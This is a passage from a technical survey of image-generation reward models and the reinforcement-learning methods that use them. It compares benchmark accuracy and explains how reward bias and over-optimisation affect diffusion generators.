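where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To find the weights, Xu and colleagues took 44,000 preference pairs, subtracted one image's answers from the other's and fitted a logistic regression to predict which image people chose. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a score simple enough to read. It also needs few preference pairs once the VLM can answer the questions. On HPDv2's test set, accuracy was 77.6% with weights fitted to 200 pairs and levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000. A group with unusual tastes could probably fit its own weights at modest cost.

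VisionReward's first fit gave some questions negative weights, even though the team had worded them all so that "yes" is the better answer. The answers overlap, since a very clear image, for example, is also clear. The team then set negative weights to zero during fitting, which makes the score more stable but builds in the designers' view of what is good. The questions include whether the colours are bright, whether the image is symmetrical and whether it can evoke a very positive emotional response. A "yes" to any of these can raise the reward but never lower it, even if the prompt asks for something dark, lopsided or sad. Only one of the 61 questions concerns the prompt, and VQAScore handles that one.

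The checklist is reliable only if the VLM answers its questions correctly. The VLM correctly answered 79% to 84% of questions about composition, quality, fidelity and safety, compared with 62% to 73% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model of the time.

Separate scores also let a developer choose training pairs more strictly. Xu and colleagues kept a pair only if the better image scored at least as high as the other on every broad dimension, such as composition or fidelity. This left about 760,000 of 1.76 million possible pairs.

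VisionReward uses the same questions for every prompt, while newer systems write criteria for each prompt. In *RubricRL* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini turns the prompt into a list of criteria, then marks the image 1 or 0 on each. The reward is the average mark, so all criteria count equally. *RubricRM* (2026) trains a smaller model to write and apply such criteria, using about 31,800 examples for image generation. Its nine-billion-parameter version was right on 72.0% of the pairs in the MMRB2 benchmark and 74.1% of those in GenAI-Bench. The team behind Arena uses rubric rewards alongside its preference model.

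Reward models that answer many questions about each image, or write a long judgement of it, take a lot of compute. Hard "yes" or "no" answers also block the gradient, because a slight change to the pixels usually leaves every answer unchanged. These models are therefore suited to choosing among generated images and to policy optimisation methods that need only the score.

### Scores from inside the generator

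To make a good picture, a generator must represent what is in the picture and how it relates to the prompt. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked in *DiT-Reward* whether a reward model could use those representations. They started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an eight-billion-parameter generator. Like many other generators, it works on latents, which are compressed versions of images that a separate decoder turns into pixels.

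DiT-Reward computes a score in four steps.

1. It adds a trace of noise to the image's latent z: z′ = 0.995z + 0.005ε, where ε is random noise. The generator learned from noisy latents, so a perfectly clean one would be unfamiliar.
2. It passes z′ and the prompt through the generator's 38 layers.
3. It takes the image features from four of the layers and averages each over all positions in the image.
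4. A small network turns the averages into a score.

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss and the same mix of data as HPSv3. Yang and colleagues also froze the generator and trained only the small network, to test how much the generator already represents about people's preferences. This version reached 72.3% on the HPDv3 test set, compared with 63.5% for the CLIP model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on similar data, although the fine-tuned CLIP was better on the other three test sets. Features from the middle and later layers were the most useful. A network that used only the first layer scored 58.7%, one that used layer 24 scored 72.0%, and accuracy declined in the last few layers.

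The design also saves time when the generator in training shares DiT-Reward's latent format, because the image doesn't have to be decoded into pixels and encoded again. On one GPU, scoring a latent took 54 milliseconds and 16.1 GB of memory, compared with 89 milliseconds and 16.0 GB for HPSv3. Without a shared format, DiT-Reward needs 154 milliseconds and 27.2 GB. A gradient could also pass through DiT-Reward without going through the decoder, although the training method that Yang and colleagues used needs only the score.

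Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained separately with DiT-Reward and HPSv3, and GPT-5 graded the results from 1 to 10. The average grade over the training run was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3. DiT-Reward led on realism and detail but fell slightly behind on fit to the prompt later in training. It may have fallen behind because its score uses the generator's image features but not its text features.

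Another advantage of a generator's features is that they work on unfinished images. Ordinary reward models are designed for finished images, and ImageReward's scores don't reliably separate good outputs from bad ones until about step 30 of 40. In *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), the score is an inner product between a generator's text and image features, much as in CLIP, but it works at any noise level. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) makes predictions less certain as the noise increases, an idea close to HPSv3's spread. With *DRM* (2026), a developer can reward each step of generation separately instead of giving every step the same final reward. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) scores latents at a noise level of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was more accurate than earlier models of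 this kind on three of four test sets.

### How accurate are they?

Four test sets have become standard. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred image higher. Guessing would give about 57% on Pick-a-Pic and 50% on the other three.

| Reward model | Starting network | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test | Gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
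| CLIP, not fine-tuned | – | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | Yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | Yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | Yes |
| VisionReward | CogVLM2 | – | – | 81.7 | – | No |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 66.8 | 72.8 or 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 | Yes |
| DiT-Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 | Yes |

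Ma and colleagues reported a score of 72.8% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they tested the released model with Pick-a-Pic's official procedure. The cause of the gap is unclear. If the lower figure is right, HPSv3 predicts individual users' choices less well than PickScore, a much smaller model from 2023. That would also weaken the case that HPDv3's filtered labels don't make such predictions worse.

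It is safer to treat DiT-Reward and HPSv3 as equally accurate. Yang and colleagues stress that DiT-Reward beats HPSv3 on all four sets, but two of the margins are only 0.2 points, and the 1.6-point margin on Pick-a-Pic amounts to about eight examples.

Two of the test sets have little room left for improvement. On HPDv2, a single annotator agrees with the group's average ranking 85.0% of the time, and HPSv3 and DiT-Reward score about the same. On ImageReward's test set, where annotators often disagree, the best score rose by only two points between 2023 and 2026. HPDv3 separates the models better. HPSv3 and DiT-Reward had the advantage of training on data from the same source as HPDv3, but that can't fully explain their higher scores, because CLIP trained on HPSv3's data did no better on HPDv3 than HPSv2 did. A large starting network also seems necessary, unless HPSv3's training settings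 suited CLIP badly.

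## How does the score change the generator?

Most methods of policy optimisation have the same aim, which Su and colleagues write as

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

Here c is a prompt, x is an image the generator makes for it, and r(x, c) is the image's score. The distribution p_θ gives the probability of each image under the generator in training, and p_ref gives its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p_θ(x) / p_ref(x)) over the generator's own images. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the generator makes more images that the reference model would rarely make. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Some methods leave the penalty out, which is equivalent to setting β to zero.

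### What the objective does to a small bias

The objective has an exact solution, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to explain reward hacking:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z.

The best distribution, p*, multiplies each image's old probability by e^(r/β) and divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to one. It is the best because the objective, written in terms of p*, is β ln Z − β KL(p_θ ‖ p*). Z doesn't depend on the generator, so the objective is highest when p_θ matches p* and the KL term is zero.

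Suppose a generator makes warm and cool portraits equally often, and the reward model scores the warm look 0.5 higher. With β = 1, the warm look becomes e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as the cool one, and its share rises to 62%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or 148, and the share rises to 99.3%.

A gap of 0.5 is small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 62% of people would pick the warm portrait and 38% the cool one. With β = 1, the generator's output happens to match that split. With β = 0.1, fewer than one portrait in a hundred is cool. A small gap in score can therefore remove most of the variety, even if the reward model's scores reflect people's preferences perfectly.

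The difference comes from the penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. Making only warm portraits would raise the average score by 0.25 and bring the KL divergence to ln 2, or about 0.69. At β = 1 the penalty would be 0.69, which is more than the gain in score, but at β = 0.1 it would be only 0.07.

Even if only 1% of the portraits were warm at the start, β = 0.1 would raise their share to 60%. But an image that the reference model never makes has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero. He et al. object to the penalty partly for this reason, arguing that it ties the generator to the reference model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. When they trained a tiny diffusion model on an artificial problem with several high-scoring clusters, a large β kept the reward from rising and a small β caused severe mode collapse.

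Values of β from different papers are hard to compare, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The solution also describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real runs usually stop earlier. Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty preserved image quality at the same reward, while *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that it mostly delayed the same faults.

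The simplest way to approach the solution is reward-weighted regression, which generates a batch of images, weights each one by e^(r/β) and trains on them as if they were ordinary training images. It wastes most of the batch when β is small. If four images score 20.1, 20.5, 20.9 and 21.3 and β is 0.1, the best one gets 98% of the weight. Black and colleagues also point out that the ordinary denoising loss only approximates the likelihood that the theory calls for. Their own method clearly outperformed reward-weighted regression.

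### Gradients through the reward model

If the reward model is differentiable, a developer can use its gradient to train the generator. Xu and colleagues did this with reward feedback learning (ReFL), published together with ImageReward. The generator removes noise as usual but stops at a random point late in the process, for example in the last 20 of 50 steps. It then estimates the finished image in a single step, and the reward model scores the estimate. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight affected a result, carries the gradient back through the reward model and that final step to the generator's weights.

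*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which finishes the image before scoring it. The gradient can then go back through all 50 denoising steps, but this takes a lot of memory and the gradient can grow too large to be useful. Going back through only the last step gave the most reward for the compute. A further variant makes two slightly noisy copies of the finished image, denoises both and adds up their gradients. This roughly doubled efficiency for about 10% more compute. AlignProp, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), goes back through a random number of steps, which is meant to limit over-optimisation.

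Methods that use the reward model's gradient are fast. DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO (Black et al.), which doesn't use the gradient.

These methods are also the most likely to find adversarial patterns, changes that mean little to a person but greatly alter a network's output. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, and the gradient gives the direction to move each one. If the score is roughly linear over tiny changes, moving each number slightly in its best direction can raise the score up to 887 times as much as random changes of the same size typically would (887 is roughly the square root of 786,432). A generator can't set each pixel independently, so it won't reach that limit, but training still pushes its images in the direction the gradient gives. Clark and colleagues deliberately used DRaFT to make adversarial examples.

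*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that memory use and exploding gradients also restrict these methods to training the steps with little noise left. The layout is largely settled by then, so errors in how the reward model scores texture, colour and sharpness probably matter more than errors in how it scores the number or position of objects.

The approach is still in use, for example in RewardDance's training of Seedream 3.0.

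### Policy gradients over denoising steps

Gradients cannot pass through many rubric rewards, or through a reward for small file size. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) needs only the score, not its gradient. It treats generation as a series of decisions. At each step the network produces a slightly cleaner image and the sampler adds a little fresh noise, so the result is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the network's output. The probability of that draw is easy to calculate, unlike the probability of the finished image, which countless different paths could have led to.

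The generator makes a batch of images and stores every intermediate step. The reward model scores only the finished images. The developer then moves the weights in the direction

r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ ln p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where x₀ is the finished image, x_t is the noisy image at step t, and the sum runs over all the steps. Each gradient in the sum shows how to make that step more likely. If the developer first subtracts an average score, the effect is easy to picture: when an image scored above average, each proposal moves towards the noise that the sampler happened to add, and when it scored below average, each proposal moves away.

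DDPO can use a batch for several updates by multiplying each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one. It also limits, or clips, this ratio so that a single batch can't change the generator too much.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, combined policy gradients with the KL penalty. They could not calculate the divergence between two distributions of finished images, but they proved that this divergence is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. They penalised that sum instead, so the generator may be penalised for reaching the same image by different steps. *DLPO* (2024) tested this kind of training on WaveGrad2, a diffusion model that generates speech.

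Policy gradients carry no information about which pixels raised the score. They can only make the generator produce more of the high-scoring outputs it already produces by chance. This makes faint adversarial patterns hard to find, at least early in training. These methods mostly expose the reward model's biases among ordinary outputs, such as a slightly higher score for one style, colour scheme or kind of face. As training continues, the ordinary outputs change, and the generator can gradually drift towards images that the reward model has never learned to score.

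DDPO and DPOK also give every step equal credit for the final score, although early steps mainly determine the layout and late steps the detail. According to *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the score has almost stopped rising by the late steps, so training on them overfits the generator to local details and worsens reward hacking. Their method trains only on a stretch of middle steps. Liang and colleagues instead train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a half-finished image, so that each step can get its own credit.

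DDPO now serves mainly as a baseline. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 rounds with each method, using the same number of images per round. The average score from HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, rose from 0.175 to 0.225 with DDPO, 0.360 with a group-relative method and 0.364 with the critic. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, DDPO's training broke down completely. The comparison may be a little unfair to DDPO, since it ran with settings designed for DanceGRPO, a group-relative method.

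### Comparing images within a group

In May 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developed for language models, to flow models. GRPO needs several possible outcomes at each step so that it can make some more likely and others less likely, but a flow model normally adds no noise after the start, so each step has only one. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that both methods solve this by replacing the fixed path with an equivalent random one. They add noise at every step and correct the velocity to compensate, which in theory leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged.

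Training on one prompt then works as follows.

1. The generator makes a group of images. Flow-GRPO uses 24.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. Each score becomes an advantage: A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update makes every step of an image more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The quantity to maximise is the average, over all images and steps, of

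min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref),

where ρ is the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one. When an update has already made a good step more than 1 + ε times as likely, there is nothing further to gain from that step. In Flow-GRPO, the KL term for a step is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities that the generator and the reference model predict, so it is cheap to compute.

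Liu and colleagues also found that the training images don't have to be high quality. Generating them in 10 steps instead of 40 blurred detail and shifted colours, but made training more than four times faster. The final reward was no lower, because the method needs only the images' relative scores.

Because step 3 divides by the standard deviation, small differences in score can push the generator as strongly as large ones. Take the four scores from before: 20.1, 20.5, 20.9 and 21.3. Their mean is 20.7 and their standard deviation is 0.447, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Now suppose the four images are almost equally good and score 20.694, 20.698, 20.702 and 20.706. The spread is a hundred times smaller, but the advantages are exactly the same.

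Tiny differences that are random mostly cancel out over many groups and just make training noisier, but those with a consistent cause add up. Suppose the warm look scores 0.005 higher than the cool one and the images are otherwise equal. In a group with equal numbers of each, every warm image has an advantage of +1 and every cool one −1, just as if the gap were 0.5. This normalization enlarges the score gap but not the KL penalty, so the penalty offers less protection against a tiny bias than the formula for p* suggests.

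Group-relative methods therefore expose small but consistent biases more than any other kind of error, especially on prompts for which the generator's images are all about equally good. Pref-GRPO, one proposed countermeasure, compares images in pairs instead of using their raw scores. Best-of-n selection, like group-relative methods, ignores the size of a score gap. If a generator produces two looks equally often and scores differ only by look, the best of four images has the favoured look 94% of the time.

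These methods are widely used. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO performed much better than training on the best image of each group, reward-weighted regression and a method that learns from pairs. Newer variants include *OP-GRPO* (2026), which adapts the method to learn from images made by earlier versions of the generator.

### DiffusionNFT

The methods described so far use the steps from noise to image. DiffusionNFT, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in September 2025, needs only the finished images and their scores. As in pretraining, it adds noise to an image and trains the generator to predict the velocity, but it also learns from bad examples.

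First it converts each score into a number w between 0 and 1:

w = ½ + ½ clip((score − group mean) / S, −1, 1).

S is a measure of spread. The generator's old and new weights predict velocities v_old and v_new for the noisy image, and the method combines them into two further predictions:

v₊ = (1 − b)v_old + b v_new and v₋ = (1 + b)v_old − b v_new.

The first lies in the direction in which the generator has moved, and the second in the opposite direction. (The constant b controls the size of the change and has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.) With v for the correct velocity, the loss is

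w‖v₊ − v‖² + (1 − w)‖v₋ − v‖².

At the start of an update, the pull towards an image is proportional to 2w − 1. An image with w = 1 attracts the generator as an ordinary training image would, one with w = 0 repels it equally strongly, and one with w = ½ has no effect. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which produces the repulsion, the reward collapsed almost at once.

The choice of S determines whether DiffusionNFT amplifies small differences in score. Zheng and colleagues suggest that S can be the spread of scores over all prompts. If that spread is 0.447, the scores 20.1 to 21.3 give w values of 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. The scores that were a hundred times closer together give values between 0.493 and 0.507, so those images barely affect the generator. If a developer instead sets S to each group's own spread, DiffusionNFT amplifies these small differences.

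DiffusionNFT is also faster, because any sampler can supply the images. In direct comparisons it was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 overstates the improvement, because Zheng and colleagues had switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before this training.

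The published DiffusionNFT loss has no KL penalty. Slowly updating the weights used to generate images stabilises training, but it keeps the generator close to its own recent versions, not to the reference model. Like policy gradients, DiffusionNFT favours whatever scores well among the generator's own outputs, so it exposes the same kinds of bias. Because it is faster, a developer may over-optimise sooner.

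DiffusionNFT has quickly become a common choice. Su and colleagues used it to test their reward model, and in 2026 Ban and colleagues used it on two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators that predict an average velocity over part of the path.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It relies on the solution p* from the start of this section. Solving that equation for the reward gives

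r(x) = β ln(p*(x) / p_ref(x)) + β ln Z.

So any generator implies a reward: the images it makes more often than the reference model does are the ones it scores highly. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z and gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(p_θ(A) / p_ref(A)) − β ln(p_θ(B) / p_ref(B))).

Training adjusts the generator's weights to make people's choices more probable under this formula. Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors in place of a diffusion model's exact image probabilities, which are too hard to compute. The loss falls when the generator improves, relative to the reference model, at estimating the noise in the preferred image, or gets worse at estimating it in the rejected one. Zheng and colleagues consider these approximations a weakness.

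There is no separate scoring network for the generator to exploit, but the generator learns people's biases directly from their choices. The ideal solution is still p*, so, as in the portrait example, if 62% of the choices favour the warm look and β is 0.1, 99.3% of the output will have the warm look. The pairs are also usually fixed in advance and often come from other generators, so they may not include the faults that the generator develops during training.

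Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by making new pairs during training. They used PickScore to choose the best and worst image in each group, so the method again needs a reward model. This version did better than one whose pairs all came from the original generator, and only Flow-GRPO beat it, though training could collapse if β was too small. Researchers are still developing methods of this kind, including *FestDPO*.

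### Optimising the noise

Noise optimisation leaves the weights alone. In ReNO, a well-known version that Abdel Magid and colleagues used for their audit of reward models, the generator makes an image from random noise in a single step and the reward model scores it. The gradient then goes back through both networks to the noise, and the system repeats the update

noise ← noise + η ∇[K(noise) + λ r(G(noise, c), c)].

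G is the frozen generator, η is the step size and λ sets the weight of the reward. K is a regularisation term that keeps the noise similar to what the generator normally starts from. It works a little like the KL penalty, but it restrains the noise rather than the finished image.

With a one-step generator, the gradient passes through only one step. Clark and colleagues describe an earlier method, DOODL, that optimises the noise through a full series of denoising steps, and note that it is slow because the search starts again for every prompt. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (November 2026) describes noise optimisation as one of several current approaches that adjust part of the generator's input. Another is to optimise the numerical representation of the prompt.

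Like DRaFT, noise optimisation follows the reward model's gradient, so it can in principle find adversarial patterns. But the generator is unchanged and the noise stays fairly normal, which rules out many of them. The starting noise also affects the layout and the people in a picture. The search can therefore change these as well as the fine detail, which exposes errors in how the reward model scores an image's content. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite cases in which the search reached high-scoring images that ignored the prompt, and in their own tests it often changed the apparent race of the person shown.

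## Do reward models understand the images they judge?

Su and colleagues tested how well reward models judge whether an image has the right objects, number, colours and arrangement, such as a red mug to the left of two green books. They found that training on human preferences makes the models worse at this.

### A test that holds the image fixed

An ordinary test gives a reward model one prompt and two images. If the image that fits the prompt is also prettier, the model could score it higher for either reason. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether the model scores a true caption higher than a false one for the same image.

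A little algebra shows why this removes beauty from the comparison. Write the score of image x for prompt c as

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c),

where a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts and m(x, c) is the remainder, which depends on the prompt. Beauty and sharpness mostly affect a(x). With one prompt and two images, the difference in score is

[a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)].

With one image and two prompts, a(x) cancels, leaving only m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂).

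Su and colleagues built eight such tests from existing collections. One uses Winoground, whose captions describe the same things in different arrangements. Two test positions, using WhatsUp and part of CV-Bench, and two test counting, using CountBench and another part of CV-Bench. The other three come from SugarCrepe, which adds, replaces or swaps objects or their attributes. The table gives the percentage correct on each test, where guessing would score 50%. Preference accuracy was measured on ImageReward's test set.

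| Model | Preference accuracy | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Bench positions | CV-Bench counting | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
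| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, not fine-tuned | 55.3 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, preference pairs only | 66.3 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, with same-image pairs | 66.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 85.3 |

The older models are close to guessing on positions and on CV-Bench's counting questions, but they do recognise some of what an image shows. When the false caption mentions something that isn't in the image, ImageReward scores the true caption higher 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the newer HPSv3.

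A result near 50% on this test doesn't prove that a reward model can't tell the two scenes apart. Ordinary preference training leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Suppose a model adds half a point when an image matches the prompt, and a full point whenever the prompt is "a dog above a cat" rather than "a cat above a dog". It will rank images correctly for either prompt, but it will always score the first prompt higher and so get only half the same-image questions right. Tests with one prompt and several images are also needed, and Su and colleagues ran some of these.

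### How much does preference training remove?

HPSv3 scores 66.9% on Winoground, while the VLM that Su and colleagues treat as its base scores 83.4%. HPSv3's preference accuracy is 10.2 points higher than that VLM's, but Su and colleagues conclude that preference training destroyed much of the base model's visual ability.

But the comparison used the wrong base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, give the base as Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model, and the training configuration they published with HPSv3 also lists Qwen2-VL. The header of the same web page lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model, which may have caused the confusion. The 16.5-point gap on Winoground therefore includes any difference between the two generations of Qwen, and someone would have to run the same test on Qwen2-VL to tell how much of the gap is due to preference training.

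Su and colleagues' own training runs give a cleaner measurement because the starting model is known. Preference training on ImageRewardDB lowered Qwen3-2B's average on the eight tests from 85.4% to 78.4%, and its WhatsUp score from 91.2% to 73.2%. The average for SmolVLM2, another small VLM, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. These average losses of about 7 points are roughly half the 12.9 points that the mistaken comparison gives for HPSv3. HPSv3's true loss could be larger or smaller than 7 points, since Ma and colleagues trained all of its weights on far more data.

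### Why ordinary pairs allow the shortcut

In an ordinary pair, the network can lower its loss by correctly estimating either bracketed term in the formula above. If the preferred image is usually the prettier one, learning a(x) is enough to rank most pairs correctly, and checking the prompt as well would lower the loss only slightly more.

Human ratings seem to encourage this. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared images from 14 open generators on six qualities and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with aesthetics but only weakly with whether the requested objects were present. It also correlated strongly with correct composition, so the raters didn't ignore the prompt altogether.

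Su and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the VLM's abilities during preference training. One was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it can change the network in only a few directions. LoRA preserved slightly more visual understanding than full fine-tuning of the same layers, but predicted preferences less accurately. Training only the last four layers instead of nine gave a similar trade-off.

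These methods limit how much the network can change, but the shortcut still works on the training data. Overfitting doesn't explain the loss of visual understanding, because the loss was even greater early in training. The new output layer may be partly responsible, because it starts from random weights and ordinary pairs don't directly train it to compare two prompts for one image.

They also tried weight merging, which averages the original and fine-tuned networks:

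merged weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights.

Preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, the fine-tuned model with no merging. Visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two endpoints, especially at small λ, where the network is closest to the original. The theory behind merging concerns performance on the fine-tuning task, so it does not guarantee anything about other abilities. The merged networks also used the fine-tuned model's output layer, which may have been a poor match for their features.

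Training the VLM's probability of answering "yes" worked better than adding an output layer. It kept most of the visual understanding but lost about 2 points of preference accuracy. The loss function may partly explain the lost accuracy. It puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. Since that difference can't exceed 1, the predicted preference can't exceed σ(1), or 73%, even when the choice is obvious.

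### CrossPairs

Changing the training data was the remedy that worked. Su and colleagues added CrossPairs, which have the same form as their test, with one image, a true caption and a false one. The loss is still the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but a(x) cancels because both captions share an image, so the network can lower the loss only by changing how its score depends on the prompt.

They made 37,444 such pairs from existing collections, without hiring annotators. When a photograph's caption stated a spatial relation, they reversed it, for example from left to right. For counting questions, they changed the correct number by one. Other false captions swapped attributes between objects, such as "a red mug with black liquid" for a black mug with red liquid. The new pairs made up 24% of the training mix, and the rest came from ImageRewardDB.

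With CrossPairs, Qwen3-2B averaged 85.3% on the eight tests, almost the same as before any fine-tuning. Its preference accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, was 66.3% with or without CrossPairs, so it could not have shown this difference in test scores. Among the individual tests, counting scores rose above the original model's, but the Winoground score recovered only about half its loss. On CV-Bench's position questions, CrossPairs lowered the score from 78.9% with preference pairs alone to 74.5%.

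Part of the benefit comes from keeping visual questions in the training. When Su and colleagues used the same collections as ordinary question-answering data alongside the preference pairs, the average reached 82.2%, which accounts for a little over half the improvement. CrossPairs also raised SmolVLM2's average, but only from 69.4% to 73.6%, still below its original 76.1%.

CrossPairs teach the network to compare prompts for one image, so some of the improvement on the same-image tests could come from fixing each prompt's arbitrary zero point. Tests that compare images for the same prompt give stronger evidence, because the zero point cancels. One such test, the alignment section of *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), pairs an image that fits the prompt with one that fits less well. CrossPairs raised accuracy there from 62.4% to 68.0%, with gains of 8.9 points on counting and 7.9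 on positions. Accuracy also rose on actions, which the false captions had not targeted.

The other evidence is from GenEval, a benchmark that checks generated images with an object detector. Su and colleagues report that their reward model beat the others by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. The 4.0% is measured against the average rival. With 50 candidates per prompt, the new model reached 64.5% on the generator SD-Turbo, compared with 62.4% for the best rival. On FLUX.1-Schnell it reached 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the best rival, plain CLIP. With only four candidates, the lead was within the sampling noise.

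CrossPairs mattered much more in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT on Pick-a-Pic prompts. With the reward model trained on preference pairs alone, GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% after 10 rounds to about 39% after 50. With CrossPairs, it rose to 61.5%. DiffusionNFT compares images for the same prompt, so fixing the zero points can't explain the difference. The predicted aesthetic score was 6.42 in both cases, so by that measure the images fit their prompts better without looking worse.

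The 61.5% is less impressive in absolute terms, because Su and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance. With guidance on, the same generator scores about 63% even before training. According to *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026), GenEval is also often unreliable when one object partly hides another, and its prompts follow simple templates. But the new reward model also gave the highest average on T2I-CompBench, which uses different evaluators.

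### How accurate are current judges?

Many developers now prompt a general-purpose VLM to judge images instead of using a model trained on preferences. Early VLM judges could be very unreliable. In MJ-Bench's alignment test, Chen and colleagues found that InternVL-Chat-V1.5, an open VLM, chose the better image 75.8% of the time when it came first and 34.8% when it came second.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with images from newer generators. Its text-to-image section has 1,000 pairs, and each judge compares every pair in both orders. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human majority 74.4% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 70.5% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 64.1%. The reward models trained on preferences did worse, with HPSv3 at 60.2%, PickScore at 58.6%, HPSv2 at 54.7% and ImageReward at 54.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models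 did worse because images from newer generators are too unlike the ones they were trained on.

These figures understate accuracy on ordinary pairs, because Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which nine VLM judges almost all agreed. They also discarded pairs on which people disagreed, which helps explain why the human annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time. The results come from the end of 2025, and stronger VLMs have appeared since.

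Accuracy was lower when both images came from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on such pairs and 79.7% on the rest, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 59.1% and 71.0%. Reinforcement learning usually compares images from one generator, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that VLMs also struggled to judge anatomical errors that people easily recognised.

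### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness in training?

A VLM judge's benchmark accuracy seems to predict how well it does at best-of-n selection. Hu and colleagues had seven VLM judges choose the best of eight outputs, and the judges' benchmark accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the chosen outputs. *Omni-RewardBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of media, reports correlations of 0.94 with downstream performance on familiar data and 0.72 on unfamiliar data.

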